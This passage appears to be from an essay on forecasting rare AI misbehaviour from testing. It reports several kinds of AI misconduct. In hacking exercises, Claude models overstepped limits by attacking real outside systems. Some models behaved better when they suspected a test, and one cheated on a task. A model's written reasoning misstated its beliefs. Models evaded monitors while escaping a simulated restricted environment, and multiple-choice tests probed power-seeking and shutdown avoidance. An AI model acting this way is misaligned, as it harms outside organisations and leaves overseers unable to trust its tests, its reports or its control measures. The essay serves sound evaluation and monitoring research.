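1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast this risk for up to 500,000 queries, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

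Jones and colleagues also tried ordinary instructions, such as telling a model to act as a medical or sales assistant, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether any of them made it choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. When no instruction in the test set had made the bad option the more likely one, the tail method's forecast of that option's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. The bell curve forecast was off by 0.18, so the tail method had only a small advantage here. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

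None of these checks went beyond about a thousand times the number of test queries. A forecast for billions of uses would extend the line much further, still based on ten points. The method also requires test queries and later queries to come from the same source, but people who want to misuse a model may change their requests after seeing what fails, and other users may find new purposes for it.

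### Situations the tests leave out

The same requirement applies to every forecast from tests. One way to see what it involves is to divide a model's uses into situations. If a share q_s of uses falls into situation s, and the behaviour occurs there with probability p_s, its overall rate is

p = Σ_s q_s p_s

Tests can measure p_s only for the situations they contain. Suppose a situation arises in 1 in 100,000 uses and the behaviour occurs in 80% of those uses. A million uses would then include about eight occurrences, but a test set without that situation would show none, however large it was.

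*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four similar incidents involving four Claude models during tests of hacking skills. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and in seven runs the models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems.

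Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal work and found no further case as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 70 million, but this rate is nearly useless for forecasting because most of those transcripts didn't involve a comparable situation. In a simulation that recreated the situation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

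The number of incidents found also depended on which transcripts Anthropic searched. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with Mythos 5, in an exercise where the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Someone repeating that exercise with that model could expect similar behaviour in about 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 35%. The result is much weaker evidence about a different exercise.

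Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict its four incidents. None of the tests included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being simulated. But Anthropic had seen milder forms of the underlying faults in earlier tests, where models sometimes interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, or took harmful risks to finish a task. A forecaster with those results could have predicted the kind of fault, but probably not its severity.

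A single run can also give a false impression of a model's tendencies. In one run, an internal research model called off its attack after working out that the systems were real, but when the researchers restarted the run from different points, the model usually carried on.

Restarting a run with altered evidence can show what the behaviour depends on. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. For Mythos 5, clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. Such experiments help developers forecast behaviour under specific conditions, which is more useful than one overall rate if they know which conditions a model will meet.

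### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic ran the same simulation on two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. They did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. Training may have improved, or the models may recognise tests more often.

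Bad behaviour in a simulation still counts as evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its statements about being in a simulation were therefore a poor guide to its actions. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only for that reason.

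UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents evidence from pre-release tests that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In 96% of cases in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema cites another figure for the same model. Anthropic had investigators read the model's internal activity in a set of audit transcripts, and a second model judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of them, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Neither percentage is enough to correct a forecast, since the awareness could have made the model behave better,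 worse or just differently. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not estimate the direction or size of the effect.

A more direct method is to change the cue and measure the behaviour again. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

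If the ratio of 34 to 7 held elsewhere, a tester whose tests were that easy to recognise would have to multiply the sampling limit by about five, so 1,000 clean tests would rule out only rates above 1.5%. For most behaviours, nobody has measured the ratio. In the worst case, a model would misbehave only in situations it could reliably distinguish from tests, and no number of clean tests would put an upper bound on the rate in use.

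The remedy is to measure how well a model can tell tests from real use, as AISI does alongside its tests of behaviour in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). If a model cannot tell them apart, or behaves the same either way, evaluators can again treat its behaviour in tests as an ordinary sample of its behaviour in real use.

### What internal readings add

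Monitors usually read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while working. Both sources are becoming less complete. A monitor has less to read when a model can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

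AISI also measured how often models could leave a simulated restricted environment without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the least protected version, an early form of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of runs overall. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions.

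Written reasoning can also be wrong. When Anthropic disclosed the first three of its incidents in July 2026, it concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn this claim, saying that what a model writes about its beliefs is not enough to establish them.

Researchers can instead read the network's activations, for example by projecting them onto persona vectors. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), says that monitoring activations might detect misaligned reasoning that never appears in the text. The team also uses internal readings to investigate why a model acted as it did, which its actions alone may not reveal.

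These readings may not be dependable. In the investigation of the incidents, they gave only weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. Lindsey describes improving, evaluating and using such monitors as urgent work. The team used to aim mainly at a full account of a network's mechanisms, and now gives more weight to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team.

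A full account of the mechanisms might have let researchers derive what a trained model would do in an untested situation. Researchers calibrate activation monitors on behaviour they have already seen, so a monitor could miss a new kind of misbehaviour. For example, a monitor for refusals could have missed emergent misalignment.

### From detection to forecast

A monitor can stop a harmful action at the last moment even if nobody can predict when the next attempt will come or how many there will be. But its record on past cases should be interpreted as cautiously as a set of tests with no failures. Anthropic found that the filters built into Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth. At 95% confidence, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Monitors that relied on the models' written reasoning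 would have missed one of the three incidents.

As with precursors, using a monitor's warnings as forecasts requires knowing how often they are false. Suppose a harmful action occurs in 1 run out of 100,000, and a monitor gives a warning before 90% of such actions but also in 0.1% of harmless runs. Over 100,000 runs, it will give an average of about 100 false warnings and 0.9 true ones. A warning raises the chance of harm about 900-fold, but to less than 1%. That may be a good reason to pause the run, but a forecast that harm will follow would nearly always be wrong.

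Once a behaviour has been detected, repeated observation can make it possible to forecast if something about it stays constant. The simplest constant is a rate, such as the share of random patterns that produce gliders in the Game of Life. Such a rate applies only to one model in one kind of situation, as the drop from 80% to 30% between Claude models shows, but testers can put the next model in the same situation and measure again. Incidents at several developers prompted UK AISI to build simulated exercises and run GPT-6 Astra through them before its public release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

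Repeated measurements can also yield a trend, though it may need frequent revision. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster rate. Both models were also ahead of Epoch AI's trend.

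The tail law that Jones and colleagues found may be the most promising of these regularities for a model already in use. They suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries, refitting the line as more queries arrive, and estimating how much longer the model can run before the risk becomes too high. The data would come from actual use, so a mismatch between tests and use would be less likely. Developers would get some warning before the first failure, but they would still have to decide in advance which behaviour to score, and start a new record whenever they changed the model.
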